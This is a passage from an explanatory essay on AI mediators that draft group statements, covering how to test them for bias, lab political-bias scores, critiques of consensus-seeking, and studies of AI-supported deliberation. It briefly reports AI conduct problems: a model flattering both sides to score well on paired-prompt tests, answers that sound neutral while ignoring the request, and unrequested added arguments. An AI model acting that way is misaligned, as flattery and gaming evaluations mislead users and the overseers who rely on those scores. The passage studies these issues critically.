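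A mediator might write this statement for the original voting-age group: "Some of us would lower the voting age to 16, and others would keep it at 18. We all want people to take part in politics." It gives each side one clause and uses no loaded words, but it omits Ben's worry about parents and Dev's condition about schools. A reader could discover these omissions only by reading Ben's and Dev's paragraphs. The people who rated the summaries had not read the opinions behind them, and participants in caucus mediation haven't read one another's opinions either.

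Ratings of representativeness are better at revealing omissions, because each person compares the text with a view they know well. But the judges in this study had not contributed to the summaries they rated. A low rating could mean that the model left out a view like the judge's, or that its input contained no such view. A mediator's operator can avoid this ambiguity by asking the participants whether the statement contains their view.

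### Who judges the judge

The researchers trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, because general-purpose LLMs predicted human ratings poorly. When LLMs were given the same instructions as the human judges, the correlation between their ratings and the humans' never exceeded 0.4 on any quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. DeliberationJudge's correlation averaged about 0.48 overall, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer LLMs may do better.

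A correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Some of that variation may be impossible to predict, since two people with the same opinion can rate a summary differently. The study can't show how much, because it has only one person's ratings for each opinion.

Errors in single ratings matter less when a tester averages thousands of ratings to compare models, as long as the errors are random. The researchers checked whether their judge ranked the five LLMs that wrote the original summaries in the same order as people did. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness and 0.90 for neutrality, but 0.60 for representativeness. Two random orders of five models would correlate at 0.60 or higher about one time in six. The evidence for the judge is therefore weakest on representativeness, which the findings about minorities depend on.

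Those findings also come entirely from the judge. An unusual opinion could get a low score because the summary left it out, or because the judge failed to recognise it in different words. The random-sample control doesn't rule out the second explanation, since opinions picked at random are no harder to recognise than any others. Minority members would have to rate summaries that included their opinions to settle how large the gap is.

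### Checking one speaker at a time

Cunningham and colleagues, who studied summaries of European Parliament debates, show why a tester should score a text separately for each person. In a made-up debate about office spending, John wants more doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. The table gives four summaries' BERTScores, a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The first column is the score for the summary against the whole debate. The second is the average score across speakers for what a reader could recover about each speaker against what that speaker said.

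| Summary | Whole debate | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful, but in different words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A summary that swaps two people's positions scores higher than an honest paraphrase when each is compared with the whole debate. Scoring by speaker ranks the paraphrase higher, but only slightly, so it still penalises a mediator for rewording.

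In the real debates, speaking order affected people's chances of being represented in the summary more than the language they used. With ordinary one-step summaries, the two Claude models represented early speakers best, the smaller Phi-4 and Gemma models favoured those at the end, and GPT-5 showed a much weaker pattern. Phi-4 left out so many speakers that its preference for left-of-centre parties appeared only after the researchers fixed the omissions. A mediator that leaves out many speakers from every party may therefore show no partisan gap in a test even if it has a partisan bias.

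Speakers of languages that are less common online also fared worse. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so the models' own translation can't be the whole cause. The Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, which may have lost some detail. The measure may also be part of the cause, because its embedding model works less well in those languages.

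DeliberationBank found no effect of order in lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. One likely reason is that the comments repeated each other, so a point the model missed in the middle of the list would turn up again elsewhere. Mediation is more like the parliamentary case, because in a group of five, Ben may be the only person who mentions parents.

### Tests for a mediator

Researchers have run only some of the tests that would reveal a biased mediator. They have applied others only to summaries, and the rest are still proposals.

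| Test | What a neutral mediator would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sizes of the two camps | Produce a mirror image of the first statement | Proposal |
| Remove one participant | React as much to losing a supporter as to losing an opponent | Run in 2022, but only as an average over everyone removed |
| Change the dialect or order but not the content | Produce the same statement, apart from random variation | Proposal for mediators; run on summaries for order |
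| Inspect all the drafts | Offer drafts that reflect every member's view | Proposal |
| Measure each side's approval separately | Win similar approval from both | Run with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024 |

Most of these tests don't need new participants. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine's questions and data are public, so an outside tester could feed the stored opinions to any mediator and examine what it writes.

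#### Reversing the majority

A tester could start with six paragraphs about the voting age, three in favour of 16 and three against, matched for length and quality. Combining all three in favour with any two against gives three possible groups, each split 3–2 in favour. Combining all three against with any two in favour gives another three, each split 3–2 against. Each paragraph appears in five of the six groups.

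The tester then scores each group's statement from −1 (keep the age at 18) to 1 (lower it to 16). Imagine that the statements average +0.30 when supporters are in the majority and −0.10 when opponents are. If *b* is the model's own lean and *m* is the pull of the majority, then

b + m = 0.30

b − m = −0.10

Half the sum of the two scores gives the lean, +0.10. Half the difference gives the majority's pull, 0.20.

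If every supporter's opinion is at 1 and every opponent's at −1, the average opinion in the first group is (3 − 2)/5, or 0.20, so this mediator follows the majority exactly in proportion to its size. That is acceptable if a mediator should treat people equally, but if it should treat sides equally, the pull should be zero. The model's lean is harder to defend on either view. It is always in the same direction and has a quarter of the effect of one member changing sides, which would move the group's average by 0.40.

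A tester who looked at only one of the groups would misread the result. From the +0.30 alone, the tester might conclude that the mediator gives majorities too much weight, and from the −0.10 alone, that it is generous to minorities.

The calculation assumes that the lean is the same whichever side is in the majority. Combining all six paragraphs creates a tied group, which can test this assumption. If the lean is constant, the tied group's statement would score +0.10. If it scored zero instead, the mediator would be neutral in a tie but more willing to follow a majority that favours 16.

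An apparent lean could also come from the model agreeing with whatever the question proposes, as may have happened in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly. To check for this, the tester could ask the same groups whether the voting age should stay at 18. A model that favours votes at 16 would still score +0.10, while one that favours whatever is proposed would score −0.10. The scale itself might also be biased, so the tester should score some human-written statements that both sides consider balanced and check that they land near zero.

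Finally, a model's wording varies from run to run. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT that allowed for this. Researchers sent each question from each user's account twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off, so they could check whether turning memory on changed the answers more than simply asking again did. Two AI judges from different companies scored the answers with the memory setting hidden from them. A tester could do the same with a mediator by running it several times on each group and hiding from the judges which side was in the majority.

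#### Removing a participant

The 2022 exclusion experiment averaged its results over everyone whose opinion was left out. To look for bias, a tester would need to compare the effect of leaving out supporters' opinions with the effect of leaving out opponents' opinions.

This comparison can mislead if the group starts out unevenly split. In a group split 3–2, removing a supporter leaves a tie and lowers the average opinion from 0.20 to zero, while removing an opponent leaves 3–1 and raises it to 0.50. Even a perfectly proportional mediator's output would therefore change more when an opponent is removed. Starting from a tied group of six avoids this problem, because removing either kind of member moves the average by 0.20.

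#### Changing the wording or the order

The dialect test changes an opinion's wording but not its meaning. Dev's "I ain't saying no to 16, just teach them first" would become "I am not opposed to 16, provided that schools teach politics first". People who speak the dialect should confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. The tester then gives each version to the reward model with the same sixteen drafts. If the predicted rankings differ, the tester can tell without a human vote that at least one is wrong.

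Tessler and colleagues report that the machine worked as well with a representative sample of the British public as with its usual volunteers, but they add that only targeted tests could confirm this for particular groups. A national sample contains too few speakers of most dialects to show how well the machine works for them.

Shuffling the order of the paragraphs is an even simpler test. The order can affect only the drafting in the Habermas Machine, but it could affect everything a mediator does if the mediator is a single chatbot with instructions.

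#### Finding the step that causes the lean

If the final statements lean, the operator can look for the source by applying the same reversal calculation to the full set of drafts, the winner of the simulated election, the winner of the real vote and the revised statement. If the drafts average +0.10, the fault lies in the drafting. If they average zero and the simulated winner scores +0.10, the reward model or the voting rule is the likely source. Comparing the drafts with the members' opinions, as Tessler and colleagues propose, would also help detect missing views, which an average position can't show.

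#### Measuring approval by side

Only people can supply the last measurement. Two opponents in one group are too few for a reliable average, so a tester would have to pool ratings from many groups that discussed the same question. The tester should also ask people whether the statement includes their view, since the 2022 smoking example showed that people can approve of a statement that leaves out their reasons.

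### When a test finds no bias

A statistical test usually starts from the assumption that there is no bias and checks whether the data contradict it. A small or noisy study seldom produces strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. A finding of "no significant bias" can therefore mean either that the mediator is neutral or that the tester collected too little data. This gives a developer who wants a clean result an incentive to run a small study.

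An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest bias that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true bias is outside the margin, and the data have to show otherwise. In practice, the tester calculates a 90% interval around the estimate and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.)

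For the reversal test, a margin of 0.05 in either direction would be equivalent to an eighth of a member changing sides. The table shows three studies that all estimate a lean of +0.02. Results from single pairs of groups are assumed to vary typically by 0.25, so the standard error is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Each interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

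| Pairs of groups | 90% interval | Significant bias? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.045 to 0.085 | No | Not shown |
| 300 | −0.004 to 0.044 | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the first two studies, but only the second is evidence of neutrality. The bias in the third is real but smaller than the tester had decided would matter. Running 300 pairs would be cheap with stored opinions but expensive with live participants.

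The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because any result can pass if the margin is made wide enough afterwards. The Habermas Machine's test of tilted statements gave a non-significant result, but its 90% interval reaches about 0.23. It would pass only if the designers had decided beforehand that a difference of about 23 percentage points was too small to matter.

The ChatGPT audit produced a similar borderline result. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07, just short of the usual significance threshold). These figures imply a 90% interval of about 0.01 to 0.15, which rules out a large lean but not one nearly twice the estimate. CITP Blog sensibly describes the lean as less clear than before the election rather than absent.

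A tester should also apply the margin to each question separately. In the editing experiments, models pushed posts towards gun control and away from the death penalty. On a scale from "against" to "in favour", these two biases would partly cancel out in an average.

### The laboratories' tests of even-handedness

AI companies run their own tests for political bias, and anyone choosing a model for a mediator will probably look at the scores. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts, one slanted left and one slanted right, and an AI grader compares how well the model engages with each. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% in November 2025, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that the three Claude 5.5 models had reached 99% by October 2026.

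Scores this close to the maximum can't separate good models from one another, and they depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes having GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A similar mistake in a mediator test would give a high score to a polite statement that ignored Carol.

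OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test that, according to The Decoder, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that range from liberal to conservative. OpenAI found that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The bias on charged prompts matters more for a mediator than the overall reduction, because people in a dispute often write angrily.

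OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's live answers showed signs of political bias, a figure that MediaPost quotes. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred to the 2025 evaluation and gave no scores for the company's newer models.

Anthropic asked three independent organisations to review Claude, and their findings were less favourable than its own. The Foundation for American Innovation found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions, although the same model had scored 94% on Anthropic's test. The other two found that Claude sometimes added unrequested opposing arguments, for example in an email supporting a cause. In a group statement, that habit would be value imposition, because the added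 argument might not come from any member.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test in which The Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted how often an answer contained arguments from only one side. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, so the figures probably overstate how one-sided the models are in normal use.

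The Post and the companies measured different things. A model that argues well for whichever side the user prefers would do very well on Anthropic's paired prompts, but might answer a neutral question with only one side's arguments. The Post's test is closer to a mediator's task because it measures whether a single text gives both sides' arguments.

### What one-user tests miss about groups

In all these tests, the model answers one person at a time. It never has to divide limited space between people who disagree, so it can't leave one person out in favour of another. A model can even score well on paired prompts by flattering both users equally, which wouldn't work for Asha and Carol because they have to share one statement.

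One-user tests also have no majority, so at best they can estimate something like the lean in the reversal example, +0.10, but not the 0.20 by which the mediator follows the larger camp. A model with no political lean could still side with the larger camp. Because the tests cover only the language model, they can't detect bias in a separate reward model or a voting rule.

The tests' categories may not fit the dispute either. OpenAI developed its test mainly for English and for American politics, and Anthropic's pairs contrast left with right. A village may be bitterly divided over where to build a bypass, but not along party lines. The minority might be people who write less fluently than their neighbours, and a model could neglect them even if it scored 99% for political even-handedness.

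Memory can also bias mediators built on consumer chatbots. In the ChatGPT audit of 167 users, the difference between answers with memory on and answers with memory off was 0.16 standard deviations larger than the difference between repeated answers. If a mediator ran in Asha's account and drew on her past conversations, its drafts could reflect opinions she never shared with the group, while the other four members would be represented only by their paragraphs. An operator can prevent this by switching memory off, and can check that it worked by running the same group's paragraphs from several members' accounts.

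## Who decides what counts as common ground

A mediator could pass all of these tests on a question the group never wanted to discuss. Somebody chooses the question, the participants and the definition of success before anyone writes anything, and examining the statements won't show whether those choices were fair.

### The choices made before anyone speaks

In the Habermas Machine's experiments, the researchers made almost all of these choices.

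| Choice | Who made it in the 2024 study |
|---|---|
| Question | An LLM drafted questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers vetted them, leaving about 5,500 |
| Participants | The researchers, through a crowdsourcing platform; for the citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation drew a random sample |
| Goal | The researchers, who trained the machine to maximise endorsement |
| Voting rule | The researchers |
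| Number of rounds | The researchers, who allowed one round of critique |
| Final wording | The model, from drafts that participants could rank and criticise but not edit |

The researchers also decided what participants would know. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample "system card" (a public record of how a tool works) for the Habermas Machine. According to the card, the machine doesn't inform participants, who are assumed to be informed already.

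In an experiment, researchers have good reason to set the rules themselves, because they can't compare groups that have each set their own. Their choices matter more if a council adopts the same design and leaves the settings as they are.

Choosing the question may be the most important decision. Palomo Hernández cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. In the experiments, a language model wrote questions based on the researchers' examples, so small details of those examples could carry over. One example asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", and the word "further" suggests that taxes have already gone up a lot. The researchers also screened questions to avoid extremist or offensive answers, but never published a definition of such answers.

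Palomo Hernández also objects that a model trained on past controversies will propose similar ones. It is unlikely to suggest reopening something nearly everyone now accepts, although political movements often begin that way. But he concedes that generating questions isn't strictly part of the tool, and a group could bring its own.

Even then, the wording of the question would favour some members. "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" suits Asha and Carol, who answer it directly, but makes Ellen look vague because she wrote about turnout. If the organisers had asked "How can we get more young people to take part in politics?", Ellen's paragraph would have been the most relevant of the five, and votes at 16 would have been one proposal among several. No reward model or voting rule can correct for the effect of the wording afterwards.

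### The case against aiming for agreement

The designers named their machine after Habermas because, as they put it, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández argues that they misread him. On his account, Habermas thinks that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. That doesn't mean the argument should end in agreement, and Habermas has called consensus "unattainable".

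Habermas also objected. According to a blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) says DeepMind had used the name without his approval. The company replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. The designers had also cited his theory as their inspiration, so his objection concerns more than the name.

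Volpe (2025) makes a milder criticism in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Zaghouani (2026) goes further in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, concluding from Volpe's work that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another.

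Palomo Hernández turns the theory into two requirements. Participants must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure, and every result must stay open to later challenge. The 2024 experiments clearly failed to meet the first, because nobody in a group could reject the question or the voting rule. The criticism that they failed the second is weaker, because the designers intend the statement as a non-binding proposal and nothing stops a group from returning to it.

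He also claims that the design rules out ending without an agreement. That is too strong if he means the machine can't describe a disagreement, since a draft like Split does. But participants had to rank the drafts, so one always won, even if all five people disliked every option. Their low ratings would be on record, yet the group would still receive a statement written as "we". Adding "no statement" to the ballot would be an easy fix. Under the Schulze method, that option would win whenever a majority preferred it to each of the drafts, though two dissenters in a group of five couldn't secure it on their own.

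Agreement can also conceal power. Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist whom Palomo Hernández cites, argued in the 1990s that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that any consensus reflects who holds power at the time and leaves somebody out. For example, the eight tenants who want a limit on rents might all endorse "We believe rents should be reviewed every year" because they expect the two opponents, who own their building, to refuse anything more. The tenants' ratings would be sincere, and the statement would score very well on every measure of approval.

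Private mediation helps a little here because a tenant can criticise the owners without them knowing who did it, but it doesn't change what the tenants think they can get.

### People who never meet

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only wrote and evaluated texts, and always did so alone, so if Ben changed his mind, it wasn't because Dev had answered him in person.

The convergence results give this criticism some support, because people's opinions moved closer together when a mediator proposed a shared text but not when they only read one another's paragraphs. But they may have changed their minds because the shared text gave good reasons.

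Sætra, writing for Communications of the ACM, goes further and says that isolated people exchanging text with a machine aren't deliberating at all. In his view, much of the democratic work happens through the friction that the machine removes, because an emotional reaction across a table can show people which values are at stake. He may be right about villagers who have to live with their decision, but it is less obvious that strangers who want to agree on a paragraph need the same experience.

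Tessler and colleagues largely accept the description in their 2026 paper. They say that private mediation gives up trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that nobody yet knows whether a good proposal needs them or whether people will stick to one without them. They also ask critics to consider that a face-to-face assembly excludes almost everyone its decision will affect, while software could include thousands.

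AI mediation doesn't require keeping participants apart. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, where people talk to one another and software moderates. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

Zaghouani summarises critics' broader worry as depoliticisation, which means treating a political conflict as a technical problem and replacing political action with optimised text. Palomo Hernández points out that the machine deals only with individuals, not with parties, unions or other organisations. This could be a loss for the tenants, because eight people writing separate paragraphs have less bargaining power than a union that can threaten to withhold rent, even if every paragraph receives equal weight.

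### How far the developers' replies go

The developers' most effective reply is that common ground doesn't have to be a shared position. Political theorists have developed this idea in detail. As *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) recounts, Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek responded to criticism of consensus by proposing "meta-consensus", which comes in three kinds:

- Normative: people agree on which values are legitimate. Asha accepts that it is reasonable to want all adult rights to begin at one age, and Carol accepts that it is reasonable to want taxpayers to have a vote.
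- Epistemic: people agree on which reasons and beliefs are credible and relevant. Dev accepts that parents might steer their children's votes, though he doubts that it would happen often.
- Preference: people agree on which options are worth considering, such as 16, 16 after politics lessons, or 18.

A group could reach all three and still split three to two on the vote. Reaching all three is a better target for a mediator than maximum endorsement, because a statement can succeed by describing the dispute accurately. This doesn't fully answer Mouffe's objection, since somebody still decides that an option such as votes at 14 isn't worth considering. But the exclusion would at least be written down where people could object to it.

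But DeepMind trained the 2024 machine to win endorsement, and a map of the disagreement would win only if people happened to like it. The reply is therefore a better defense of a mediator that someone could build than of the one DeepMind tested.

Tessler and colleagues also say that the mediator is only one part of a larger process, in which it writes statements for the parties to approve while other systems or people gather opinions and manage the conversation. If the tenants can organise beforehand and reject the statement afterwards, mediation takes little away from them. But this reply depends on that larger process existing. The designers list efficiency among the machine's advantages, and a council that buys it to save money may be tempted to cancel the public meeting.

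Human mediators make the same kinds of choices, often with less scrutiny. The European citizens' panels bring together randomly selected people to advise the European Commission. The organisers' staff combine the discussion groups' proposals into the final set that everyone votes on, and few participants could say exactly how the staff did it. A computer system can keep a record of every draft and ballot, which is an advantage if the operator publishes it.

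Software still spreads a bias more widely than a human mediator does. A mediator who habitually gives tenants too little say affects only their own cases, while software with the same habit affects every group that uses it with the same settings.

### Letting participants set the rules

If the settings are political choices, the obvious remedy is to let the group make them. People have done this for at least one important algorithm. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys after patients, doctors and advocates objected to the old ones. Several rounds of public feedback produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten variables, but the process took about 20 years.

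Zaghouani proposes something quicker for mediators, though nobody has tested it. The system would score each candidate statement with a formula:

score = αE + βC + γD − δO

E is predicted endorsement. C measures how well the statement covers the main clusters of opinion, D does the same for minority clusters, and O measures how much the statement leaves out of the criticisms people marked as important. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. Before the deliberation starts, facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on a permitted range for each weight and sign these ranges as a "deliberation constitution".

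The weights can easily decide the result. Imagine one bland draft and one detailed one:

| Draft | E | C | D | O | Score, weights 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Detailed | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

A group can reasonably care mostly about endorsement, which leads to the bland draft, or weigh everything equally, which leads to the detailed one.

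If participants choose the weights, they need a way to make that choice. If they vote by majority, the majority can pick the rule that suits it. Choosing the rule before anyone knows the question helps, because people can't be sure which side they will be on. It helps less in a town where the same minority loses every time, because its members already expect to be on the losing side. Each voting rule's guarantees are also hard to explain in five minutes, so many groups would probably accept whatever the operator recommends.

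Zaghouani would also let participants challenge the text. For each clause, the system would show which people's contributions probably influenced it, based partly on whether the clause changes when it is generated again without a given contribution. Dev could then find out whether his condition about schools had any effect, and anyone could flag a clause that misrepresented them. Everyone would get at least three challenges per round, and people in smaller clusters would get more. The formula is 3 + 2(1 − p), where p is the cluster's share of the representation. A member of a cluster with a 20% share would get 4.6 challenges and a member of one with an 80% share would get 3.4, so an operator would have to round. Participants would have to ratify the final statement and could veto it.

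This addresses Palomo Hernández's complaint about procedure better than the 2024 design did, but it is more complex. Zaghouani himself cites a test in which simply choosing the best of several AI answers performed six times as well as the best of several elaborate schemes for having models deliberate.

### Rival mediators, human editors and minority reports

A group could also routinely choose between statements written by mediators from different companies, much as participants in 2024 chose between the machine's statement and a person's. No single mediator would then control the group's options, but if each is trying to win the group's approval, the competition could favor the most flattering one.

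Habermolt already divides the writing among its users' agents. As Low and colleagues explain, the platform also recalculates the result whenever a user edits an opinion. Having no final statement fits the requirement that results stay open to challenge, but it could be awkward for a council that has to sign a contract based on a statement.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. A facilitator who knows the village may notice that a statement about "the bypass" ignores the farm it would cut in half. The facilitator, unlike a model, can also be fired for doing the job badly. But editing brings back the human bias that the machine was supposed to reduce, and a small change made after the vote could undo what the group approved. The safest arrangement would be to publish the model's draft beside the edited one and let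 the group vote again.

Minority reports are simpler still. Ben and Carol could attach their own paragraph to the group statement, much as judges publish dissenting opinions. Zaghouani's proposal includes a weaker version, in which every candidate statement must contain at least one minority criticism and a line naming the values still in conflict. If the model writes that line, it can understate the dissent. Letting the dissenters write their own report avoids this and shows outsiders that the group statement wasn't unanimous. It might also make compromise less likely, because people who can publish their own version have less reason to bargain over the shared one.

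### An AI that writes nothing for the group

The most radical way to limit a mediator's power over wording is to have it write nothing for the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), by Revel and Pénigaud, provides the framework for an "AI reflector", which would help people examine their own views and then write a synthesis. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026, tested only the first of these steps.

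The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone first read a short neutral introduction and stated a position. For the next seven minutes, one third talked to a chatbot, one third answered written questions alone, and one third watched an unrelated video. Each group then held its discussion by text, with no AI taking part.

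The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and to help people separate what they knew from what they assumed. The chatbot also asked people how someone on the other side might reason. The written questions covered the same points, so comparing the two shows what the conversation added.

An LLM then scored the discussions on a standard quality index that rewards giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which would put about 62% of them above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone, and reflecting alone made no detectable difference.

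The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, where the gap with the video groups was 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, quality was similar whatever people had done beforehand. This is encouraging for mediation, which is meant for people who disagree.

One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of arguing that it had just encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a Gemini model and had people check 108 messages. Both checks supported the scoring, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's designers, also co-authored this study.

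A chatbot that writes nothing for the group could still steer its members in private. During the seven minutes, 13.8% of the people who used it switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of those who reflected alone and 6.4% of those who watched the video. But after the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about the same distance from their starting positions and, on average, in the same direction. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot didn't strongly steer people on these three issues, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

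People who used the chatbot also reported 0.15 standard deviations more empathy for their opponents than those who reflected alone. By the end of the discussion, the three conditions had converged on most survey measures.

This design has a clear advantage for a group worried about having values imposed on it, because every word of the discussion comes from a member. Opinions within the groups also converged, most of all in those that had used the chatbot. But a discussion among three people doesn't produce a text that a council can adopt, so somebody still has to write one. The researchers also chose the policies and prepared the introductions, so they kept the power to set the agenda.

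### When the dissenter has less power

The group members so far have been at least nominally equal. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups with unequal power. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three in each group to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". They gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, in decisions about whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect pay.

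Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o joined the chat every eight messages with a counterargument of its own, usually phrased as a gentle question. In the others, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own ideas. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be passing on the junior's views.

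The private channel seems to give a dissenter less protection, judging by the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, although one might expect it to give more.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

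Interviews show why. Seniors found it easy to dismiss the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI posted a junior's idea, the junior watched the group ignore it and couldn't defend it as their own. When the AI made its own arguments, the junior was no longer the only one disagreeing and lost nothing if the seniors dismissed them.

Only 12 juniors experienced each kind of AI support, in a 20-minute role-play, so the exact figures are uncertain. Juniors with the private channel typed more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across the experiment, about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

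The Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem. It rewrites everyone's opinion, so AI wording doesn't identify the dissenter, and everyone's vote counts equally. The juniors, by contrast, could express their opinions but had little influence over the outcome. Employees would be in a similar position if their company used a mediator to collect their views but left the decision to managers, however fairly the mediator summarized those views.

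The study also complicates the usual advice that a mediator shouldn't add arguments of its own. The AI's counterarguments came from outside the group, which makes them a form of value imposition, yet they improved the juniors' experience. This may be because everyone knew the arguments were the AI's own. People are free to reject an argument labelled as the machine's, but its source is unclear when it appears in a statement that begins "We believe".

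### Authority outside the group

A group that controlled its question, its voting rule and its final text would still depend on whoever built the model. Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that research like this makes AI more appealing to the public and weakens demands to regulate it. He gives no evidence that this motive affected the design, but the possibility is still a good reason to have outsiders test the model, especially if a group wants to discuss regulating technology companies.

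AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, including on political subjects, but they write them for millions of users, not for a village that disagrees about a bypass. A rule that suits a chatbot, such as mentioning opposing views, can lead to value imposition in a mediator. The group can't vote on the rule and may not know it exists. An operator has more control with a model that anyone can download. The self-reflection researchers used one and published their instructions, so outsiders can check what they asked the model to do. This control doesn't remove leanings the model acquired in training, and the operator's own wording can introduce new ones, as the guideline in Grok's instructions did.

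Governments have also begun to define neutrality. The US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. People who regard inclusion as part of fairness will see that definition as partisan, while people who think models already leaned left will see it as a correction. Either way, the government has decided which ideas count as ideology, a decision that a neutral mediator would have to leave to the group.

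The order covers what federal agencies buy, so it does not directly bind a mediator that a village sets up for itself. The conflict of interest is greater when an agency consults the public about its own policy, because the same government could define neutrality, choose the question, pay for the mediator and receive the statement.

Palomo Hernández notes that only its designers had used the Habermas Machine, in their own experiments. Public bodies have tried other kinds of AI in consultations. In spring 2023, the organisers of a European citizens' panel on studying and training abroad used the image generator DALL-E to make portraits of imaginary people, so that participants would empathise with those the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

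The panel's members could at least discuss those portraits and vote on the final recommendations, while the women the portraits represented could not. An AI mediator working for a public body would create the same gap between participants and everyone else, because normally only participants can critique a statement or flag a clause. Publishing the question, drafts, ballots and any dissent would let everyone else see how the group reached its statement, but they would also need someone with the authority to reopen the statement.
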